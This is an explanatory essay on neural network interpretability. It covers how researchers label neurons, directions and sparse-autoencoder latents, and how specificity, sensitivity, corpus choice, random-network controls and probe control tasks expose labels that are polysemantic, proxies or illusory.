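# What Neural Network Features Represent: How Interpretability Methods Assign Content, and the Problems of Polysemanticity and Proxies

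## What it means to say that a unit represents something

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what a network learns, and the numbers inside the finished network come without labels. Researchers therefore pick an internal part, look at what it responds to, and give it a short label, such as "dog", "curve", "closing bracket" or "reasoning". In doing so, they claim that the part represents something, and people rely on that claim when they explain a model's errors or try to change its behaviour.

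In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of saying what units represent to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on small networks whose neurons encoded recognisable properties of concepts. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and more complicated patterns in later layers. A year later Karpathy and colleagues found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. By 2024 researchers were labelling parts of models with billions of parameters, mostly using a second network to identify candidate parts.

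### Neurons, directions and SAE latents

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they change with every input. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers also share a running total called the residual stream. It holds one long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and every layer adds its own output to each list.

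Researchers attach labels to three kinds of unit in such a network. The simplest is the neuron, a single entry in a layer's list. An entry is worth studying on its own only if the architecture singles it out, which only some layers do. In the blocks of a transformer known as multi-layer perceptrons, each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, so each number has a distinct role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for entries of this sort. Word embeddings, the lists that stand for words at a network's input, have no such step. Multiplying them all by the same random invertible matrix, and building the inverse into the weights that read them, would change their entries completely but leave the network's outputs identical. The same is true of the residual stream, so it makes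 no sense to ask what its 317th entry stands for.

One can look for a direction in a layer's activations, which is a fixed set of weights used to add up all the entries. If a layer has two entries with activations 3 and 4, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A neuron is the special case that puts all the weight on one entry. The best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". Barez and colleagues think the general idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

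The remaining kind is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to study. The motive is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap; if it holds, the list of candidate directions has to be longer than the list of neurons. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

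z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b and D are what the SAE learns. Each entry of z is a latent. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. Training minimises the average, over a large corpus, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector, which ties the decomposition to what the network computed. Minimizing this term alone would achieve little, since an SAE with more latents than the layer has dimensions can copy h perfectly with most of its latents switched on. The right term penalizes activity by adding up the absolute values of the latents, and would drive them all to zero if nothing opposed it. The constant λ sets how strongly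 activity is penalized relative to reconstruction error.

Penalizing the number of active latents would match the goal better than penalizing the sum of their values. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the count is flat almost everywhere, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. With the sum, the SAE could halve every latent and double the length of every column of D, which would cut the penalty in half without switching anything off. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. The penalty still makes latents too small even when their property is clearly present, a problem that newer designs avoid. A top-k SAE, for instance, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

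This training objective includes no human categories, such as horses or bridges. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on one of its Claude models and had a second language model label the latents, with labels such as "transit infrastructure" and "sycophantic praise". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that training guarantees a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well, but does not guarantee that this basis is unique or that its members correspond to concepts.

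### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind call an internal state that represents something a vehicle, and they call what it represents its content. On a map, the blue line is a vehicle and the river is its content. For a latent labeled "horse", the vehicle is a number inside a computer and the content, if the label is correct, is horses.

Interpretability researchers have tended to use "feature" for both the vehicle and what it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. In the same paper, they wrote that one neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars and "not some subtle shared feature", where "feature" means something in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for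 things in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also count curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

"Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define. It considers counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would admit "cat plus car" alongside "cat". It also considers any property that humans understand, but that would exclude chemistry nobody has described yet, which a network that predicts protein structure may pick up on. It tentatively settles on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concedes that this is slightly circular. More recent definitions tend to focus on the structure in the network that carries the content. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi and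 colleagues count any subspace as a feature and leave it to further evidence whether the subspace means anything. Using "feature" for a unit that one treats as carrying a single content, and "property" for the thing in the world, avoids the confusion.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the search for vehicles and the search for contents are different lines of research. A researcher could know for certain which latent drives a classifier's "horse" output and still not know whether that latent represents horses, manes, or large brown animals with four legs. A theory of content should explain what makes one of these answers right.

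### Specificity and sensitivity

The usual first check on a label is to count. Suppose that 1,000 inputs in a data set activate the unit with the label "horse", that 600 of them show a horse, and that the data set contains 2,000 inputs with horses. Specificity is the share of activating inputs that fit the label: 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. Sensitivity is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit: 600 out of 2,000, or 0.3. (Statisticians call these precision and recall. In medical testing "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test clears.)

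Specificity and sensitivity measure different errors. With a specificity of 0.6, 400 of the 1,000 inputs that activate the unit contain no horse. The unit also fails to activate on 1,400 of the 2,000 inputs that do contain a horse, because its sensitivity is only 0.3. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the unit will notice the first error but miss the second.

Both numbers also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as the data and the threshold above which the unit counts as active. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, and often raises specificity. A specificity of 0.6 is impressive if the 2,000 horses are among a million inputs, where a unit that fired at random would have a specificity of 0.002. It is much less so if they are among 4,000 inputs, where random firing would give 0.5.

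### Four claims in "this unit represents horses"

In machine learning, "representation" often means any intermediate activation, whatever it does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that explanations of model behaviour usually need something stronger. Her three criteria are the natural place to start: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the property. The first criterion is worth splitting in two, because a unit can meet one part and fail the other.

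The claim that a unit fires on horses is the easiest to support and the least definite. The evidence for it is the unit's activations on a sample of inputs, scored for specificity and sensitivity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a bit of surface texture, and correlation gives no reason to pick one of these as what the cell represents.

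**Horses can be decoded from it.** To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts "horse" from the unit's activations, and measure its accuracy on inputs it has not seen. A unit can pass this test without firing on horses. If it is active on everything except horses, its activity is enough to determine perfectly whether a horse is present.

Decodability also requires more than a statistical dependence between the unit and the property. If half the images contain a horse, and the chance of a horse is 60 per cent when the unit is on and 40 per cent when it is off, the unit carries about 0.03 bits of information about horses, but no guess based on the unit alone can have an error rate below 40 per cent. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result: positive mutual information (the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another)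 does not ensure that any readout gets below a given error. Even where all the information is present, its format matters. Baker and colleagues note that the retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but a linear decoder can extract it only after several more stages of processing in the brain.

**The network uses it as information about horses.** Testing this claim requires setting or removing the activation and seeing what changes downstream. A probe cannot show that the network uses the unit. If a unit copied "horse" faultlessly from elsewhere but all its outgoing weights were zero, every probe would succeed on it, even though deleting it would change nothing. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that such cases exist.

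A change in the network's output is not enough either. If removing the unit turns the output into gibberish, the unit mattered, but this is hardly evidence that it carried information about horses. Ronge and colleagues take a more demanding condition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network without that part can no longer solve sums that it could solve before. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful intervention supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not show that the unit is the only mechanism at work or that the effect will persist on new kinds of input.

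**A unit that represents horses can be wrong about them.** Evidence of this would be an input without a horse that gives the unit its usual value for horses and that later layers treat as a horse. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation presupposes an internal state that mistakenly represents "waltzes" as a verb. Correlation alone can't account for such errors. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but she reaches to the wrong side.

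Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation can do without them. Harding's reason for keeping it seems better for labels. People study these networks largely to explain their failures, and someone who finds 400 inputs without a horse among the 1,000 has to decide whether to call them failures.

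### Several contents, or a neighbouring one

How to interpret the unit depends on what those 400 inputs show. If they are all pictures of accordions, which have nothing obvious in common with horses, the natural conclusion is that the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it represents several things, of which the label names one. The remedy is to add to the label ("horses; also accordions") or find a better unit.

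Suppose instead that the 400 are saddles on racks, riding boots and empty stables, and that most of the 1,400 horses the unit missed are wild. The unit then probably represents riding equipment, a single property that often appears in photographs of horses. This property is a proxy for the one in the label, and the remedy is to replace the label. Specificity is 0.6 and sensitivity 0.3 in both cases, so these scores don't distinguish them.

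Real units can be hard to classify. The "coffee" unit in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper also activates on coffins. Because the two words share their first four letters, the unit may be responding to a piece of spelling that merely goes along with coffee, rather than representing two unrelated things. A mule among the 400 would be even harder to interpret, since the unit's content might be wider than "horse" or the network might have misclassified the mule as a horse. The count may also fail to reveal a proxy. If every horse in the data wore a saddle, and no saddle appeared without a horse, a saddle unit labeled "horse" could score 1.0 on both measures.

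## Labelling a unit by the inputs that activate it

The oldest way to label a unit is to look at what activates it. A researcher runs a large collection of inputs (a corpus) through the network and records the unit's activation on each one. She sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation, reads the first ten or twenty, and writes down what they have in common.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure to the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and recorded the 768 numbers in the final layer that represent each question as a whole. They then sorted the questions by one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221. Three of the questions near the top asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "questions about the meaning of songs"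 seemed to be a good label, but it no longer fit when they changed the corpus.

### Synthesised images and Network Dissection

With photographs, the top examples are often ambiguous. If the ten strongest images for a unit all show dogs on lawns, the unit may respond to dogs, to grass or to both. Feature visualisation tries to settle this by constructing an image. A program starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats both steps many times. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but changes the weights instead of the image. If the final image shows fur and snouts but no green, the lawn was probably incidental.

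Without constraints, the program tends to produce speckled patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore add penalties that favour smooth, natural-looking images, so the result partly reflects their own expectations. The synthesised image also shows only the extreme of the unit's activation range. For both reasons, it makes sense to compare it with real examples, as Chris Olah and colleagues did in 2017 in the online journal *Distill*. Barez and colleagues credit the *Distill* studies with arguing that networks contain features people can understand.

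A person still had to look at these images and choose a word. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaced that judgement with a count. It uses a collection of images in which people have marked, often pixel by pixel, where there is a dog, a door, a striped surface and so on. A unit in an image network produces a map of activations, one for each location in the image. Bau and colleagues set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations, enlarge the map to the size of the image, and compare the area above the threshold with the area marked "dog":

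overlap = (pixels that are active and marked "dog") / (pixels that are active, marked "dog", or both)

The method calculates overlap by adding up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

The overlap score combines specificity and sensitivity, with pixels taking the place of inputs:

1/overlap = 1/specificity + 1/sensitivity − 1

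A specificity of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.3 give an overlap of 0.25. The score is lower for a unit that misses dogs, whereas looking only at the unit's top examples doesn't reveal those misses. But the threshold of 0.04 is low. A unit with a specificity of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.2 passes, even though 95 per cent of its active area lies outside dogs. Calling such a unit a dog detector means only that "dog" was the best match on the list of labels. The method also can't return a label for something that nobody marked in the images.

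### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read the top examples for 34 million latents. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automate this work, labelling neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. GPT-4 received passages that activated a neuron, together with the activations, and wrote a short description of the pattern. To test the description, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 with a passage and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would activate at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

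Simulation scoring assumes that a good label should let someone who has never seen the unit predict what it does. The method takes a lot of compute, because the simulating model has to predict an activation for every token. Researchers therefore usually tested a small number of passages, mixing those that activated the unit most strongly with some random ones, so the score gives too much weight to the strongest activations.

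Paulo and colleagues built a cheaper pipeline, which the non-profit EleutherAI maintains as an open-source library called Delphi. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model in 256-token passages and recorded the activations of its SAE latents. They then had Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, label each latent from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised and their activation strengths written underneath. They estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs $200.

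They also replaced simulation with simpler tests. A typical latent is active in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so they reason that a label should above all separate the passages where the latent is active from those where it isn't. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a passage, then answers whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

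The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". The label can do well in fuzzing, because the incorrect examples usually mark some other word. It will do worse in detection if the test includes passages about money that use the word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

Some latents don't suit labels based on the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes the model to produce words related to reputation. It activates on inputs where such a word is likely to come next, and these inputs have little else in common. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. The obvious way to label this latent is by its effect on the output, but a pipeline that uses only activating inputs has no access to that effect.

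Other latents never get a label because they activate too rarely. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens. The share fell to 5 per cent when Paulo and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length the SAE was trained on, and to 1 per cent when they kept the short passages but switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

### What the top examples leave out

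The strongest activations are a small and unusual part of a unit's range. In an audit of Delphi's labels, published on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that top examples often look clean, whereas the weaker activations, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total, look different and much noisier. A label based only on the top examples could therefore be wrong. For example, a unit that responds to riding equipment might be labelled "horses" because photographs of mounted horses contain the most equipment and fill the top ten places, while boots and empty stables rank lower and go unexamined.

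One remedy is to show the labelling model weaker examples too. Paulo and colleagues tried several ways to choose the 40 excerpts. Using only the strongest excerpts produced short, specific labels that described those excerpts accurately but failed on the rest. Random sampling produced labels that covered more of the activation range but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Taking equal numbers from each tenth of the range sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative. If the weaker activations are a mixture of concepts, perhaps no short phrase fits them all, and the label would have to list several.

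The rest of the BERT study shows that the choice of corpus matters at least as much. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted 58,645 Wikipedia sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221, and the top sentences began with a date and reported a historical event. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each of the three corpora on its own would have supported a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

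To test whether this was due to chance, the researchers read sets of ten sentences from four corpora without knowing how each set was chosen. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. Two people read each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, 82 per cent of those from random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. On average, they counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

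The most troubling result is that random directions, which nobody has any reason to think meaningful, produced patterns just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one topic lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and alike. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in France share Flemish names, and in the ten northernmost towns in Italy most people speak German, but neither list shows that latitude represents a language.

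The four corpora also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier can tell them apart, and each corpus has its own extreme points in any given direction. Some of the patterns may have been subjective, since the six readers' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Some patterns did hold across corpora. For 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four corpora. This is more than chance would produce, since a random order would give a steady trend in any single corpus only 1.7 per cent of the time. "Neuron" here means an entry in the final layer's output. No nonlinear function acts on these entries one by one, so by the criterion of Elhage and colleagues there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The study is therefore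 better evidence against the labelling procedure than against neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to check a label on several corpora applies to any kind of unit.

### Inputs that ought to activate the unit

A list of activating inputs, however long, can't reveal low sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 short texts that activate a latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This differs slightly from sensitivity to a label because the new texts are modelled on the examples, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

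They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 latents they kept 2,061. The others activated too rarely, or stopped activating when the researchers cut the text down to a short excerpt. Most of those that remained scored well. But of the 1,347 latents with automatic label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6 per cent of the latents with the best labels missed at least half of the texts that seemed to fit. (Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as showing that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, which is not what it found.)

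With only ten texts per latent, some of the 82 could have activated on so few by chance. A latent that would activate on 70 per cent of such texts in the long run has about a 15 per cent chance of activating on five or fewer out of ten. Its chance of activating on two or fewer is about 0.2 per cent, so chance is a much weaker explanation for the 23.

Another worry is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. To check, human judges compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples for that latent, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating texts. This suggests that human readers don't notice what separates the texts that activate these latents from those that don't.

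Tian and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of missed inputs is feature absorption, in which a specific latent such as "algebra" takes over inputs from a general one such as "math". The comparison covers only the latents that passed the filters, which removed 51 per cent at the smaller size and 79 per cent at the larger. It mostly leaves out rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, and I see no strong reason to assume they would score equally well.

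### Why a vague label can score well

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often Delphi's labels are wrong, using the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wrote their own label for each latent and judged Delphi's by criteria such as accuracy, clear scope and readability. The criteria are demanding, and the judgements are their own. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described an input pattern when the latent was better described by its effect on the output. Two were false, including "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or far too long. Nine of the 50 labels, the false ones and those with the wrong scope, misdescribed the activating inputs.

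One would hope that detection and fuzzing scores expose such labels. To find out, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label 27 latents by hand, with tools for testing their own prompts and for changing a latent's activation. They also built an automated agent that could run similar experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the scoring:

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
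|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The careful labels scored worst. For one latent, Delphi's label was "so far", which scored 97.5 per cent in detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. Since the longer label includes "so far", anyone applying it properly should recognise nearly all the passages that the shorter one picks out. Either the additions were wrong, or the scoring model misapplied the longer label. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the second explanation for the human labels in general. They also see weak evidence that many latents have no clean one-sentence description, which would limit the scores of human and automated labels alike. With 27 latents and one scoring model, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

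Vague labels have another advantage, which would remain even with a perfect scorer. Suppose a corpus of a million passages contains 20,000 legal texts, and a latent labelled "legal text" is active on 100 passages, all of them leases. The latent's specificity for this label is 1.0, but its sensitivity is 100 out of 20,000, or 0.005. If a detection test uses the 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, only about two of the random passages will be legal texts, so a scorer relying on the label will answer about 198 of 200 correctly, or 99 per cent. The correct label, "leases", could score only one percentage point higher. To distinguish the two labels, the test would need more inactive legal texts, such as employment contracts.

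In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counts how many latents share a label. Researchers had labelled 722 latents from two language models by hand for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels. 82 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone applied to 101. Identifying one latent among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

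A high detection score for "plural nouns" shows that the phrase predicts when a latent is active, but not that it predicts this latent's activity any better than that of the other 100. McCann proves that two latents with the same label and the same pattern of activity must receive the same detection score. This is almost trivial, since no description of the activating inputs could separate such a pair. McCann also proposes a more useful test, but has not yet run it. For each latent, the test finds others that are active on similar texts, then checks whether the label helps a model tell texts that activate only the first latent from texts that activate only one of the others. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

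People wrote these labels, so McCann's expectation that machine-written labels would be shared more often is a conjecture. The paper's figures of 470 latents for one model and 277 for the other don't add up to 722, even after removing the single duplicate it mentions. Shared labels are also not always a fault. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from two models and 18 layers, and a network may well carry the same information through several layers. The label could then be right for every one of these latents, although it would not identify a single latent.

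### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If label scores measure what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings the scores were similar, and for the largest model the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models.

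Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps explain why. They took a trained model and replaced each token's vector with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, and label scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights, by contrast, still gives the word "tasks" roughly the same vector on each occurrence, so the SAE can devote a latent to that vector. The label "the word 'tasks'" would be accurate and would score highly, but the regularity it describes was already in the text.

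Some labels were less accurate. One latent in a randomised model had top examples containing "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds plausible but misses the spelling that the examples share.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had labels that scored well. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more were harder to label. The average score doesn't show this difference, because the label of a latent for a single word can score as high as that of a latent for an abstract topic.

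The experiment shows that a high average score is evidence of learned concepts only if the same procedure scores lower on a suitable random network. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They mention earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be an especially hard case, since individual words are already rare and meaningful.

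Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on real language models while either holding the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or limiting how far the decoder's directions could move. The labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, though this comparison rests on a single run. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turned that far could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was orthogonal to it at the start, so this version could still learn a considerable amount.

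Scores that rely on human annotations seem to do better on such checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches the latents of image SAEs to concepts that people marked in the images, much as Network Dissection did, and scores each match by F1, an average of specificity and sensitivity that is low if either is low. These scores dropped clearly when the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. This is an easier test than Heap and colleagues' test, in which the SAE was trained and only the network underneath it was random.

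## Training probes to find a property in the activations

In probing, a researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then trains a probe to predict it from a network's activations. Labeling a unit by the inputs that activate it works in the opposite direction, from the unit to a property. A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about nouns, but not that they represent nouns. Researchers have refined the method in several ways to get stronger evidence of representation.

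### Training and testing a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher needs a data set in which people have marked the property, for example sentences with a part-of-speech tag on every word. She runs the sentences through the network without changing its weights and saves the activation vector h for each word at some layer. She then trains the probe on most of these vector-tag pairs and tests it on the rest.

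The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

q(z | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to put more probability on the correct tags. For a yes/no property, subtracting one row of W from the other gives a direction in activation space, so a linear probe provides both a unit and its label. A nonlinear probe first passes h through one or two hidden layers, so it can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

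A probe's accuracy on the test set is hard to interpret by itself. Belinkov's example of 87.8 per cent would be poor if 90 per cent of the words had the same tag. Researchers therefore compare a probe with always guessing the same answer, or with a probe trained on word embeddings (which are the same in every context) or on a copy of the network with random weights. Random networks do surprisingly well in these comparisons, as they did on label scores.

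### What a low loss proves

A probe's loss supports a more exact conclusion than its accuracy. Let Z be the property and H(Z) its entropy, the uncertainty about Z in bits before anyone looks at the activations. The information that h carries about Z is the amount by which h reduces this uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left for an ideal reader who knows the true probabilities p(z | h). Nobody has these, but the probe supplies an approximation q(z | h). Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q over the correct answers, and it splits into two parts:

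loss = H(Z | h) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits it costs to use q when the true probabilities are p. It is never negative, so the loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h). Replacing H(Z | h) with the loss therefore gives a lower bound, which Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, state in terms of code lengths:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

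If half the inputs have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe loss of 0.3 bits means that the activations carry at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits about the property. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe gives to the correct answers is 2 to the power −0.3, or about 0.81. Most software uses natural logarithms and would report the same loss as 0.21 nats. The loss must be measured on inputs that the probe has not trained on, because a probe can drive its training loss to zero by memorising.

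This is only a lower bound, so a high loss doesn't show that the information is missing. A loss of 1 bit, for example, would show only that the activations carry at least zero bits, which is always true. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had a language model choose routes in symbolic environments and trained a probe to find the continuation of the route not taken. The probe got 2 per cent of 293 test pairs right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5 per cent. Sion doesn't conclude that the model failed to represent the other route, because the result shows only that this probe didn't find it.

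### Why presence is weak evidence of content

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a document with an encrypted copy. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. For the same reason, unique serial numbers for sentences would carry as much information about grammar as BERT's activations do. A network's input already contains everything that its activations could reveal about that input, so a layer doesn't accomplish much merely by containing that information.

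A strong enough probe can find almost any property of the input by computing it from the information in the layer's activations. When the probe does this computation itself, we learn little about the network from its success.

A network can also encode information that it never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property. The property therefore could not help the networks do the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

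Hewitt and colleagues respond to the first problem by redefining the quantity to be measured. They ask how much uncertainty about the property remains when the best probe in a stated family, such as all linear probes, predicts it from the activations. Encryption greatly increases that uncertainty, and useful computation reduces it. The choice of family is therefore a hypothesis, possibly a wrong one, about how the network stores the property.

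### Control tasks

To test how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept it the same in every sentence, and trained the probe to predict it. No network would have learned these tags from text, so the probe can do well only by identifying the word from h and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

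They probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only slightly better on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units reduced its score on the random tags to 80.6 and hardly lowered its score on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

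Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first contextual layer was more accurate than the second, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. This would also help a probe predict real tags, since many words nearly always have the same tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts a language model scored 74.48 per cent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although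 the paper's other tests had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe contributes to success on a control task. I think this assumption is the likely problem, because the probe has to get the word's identity from the activations, and some networks make this easier than others.

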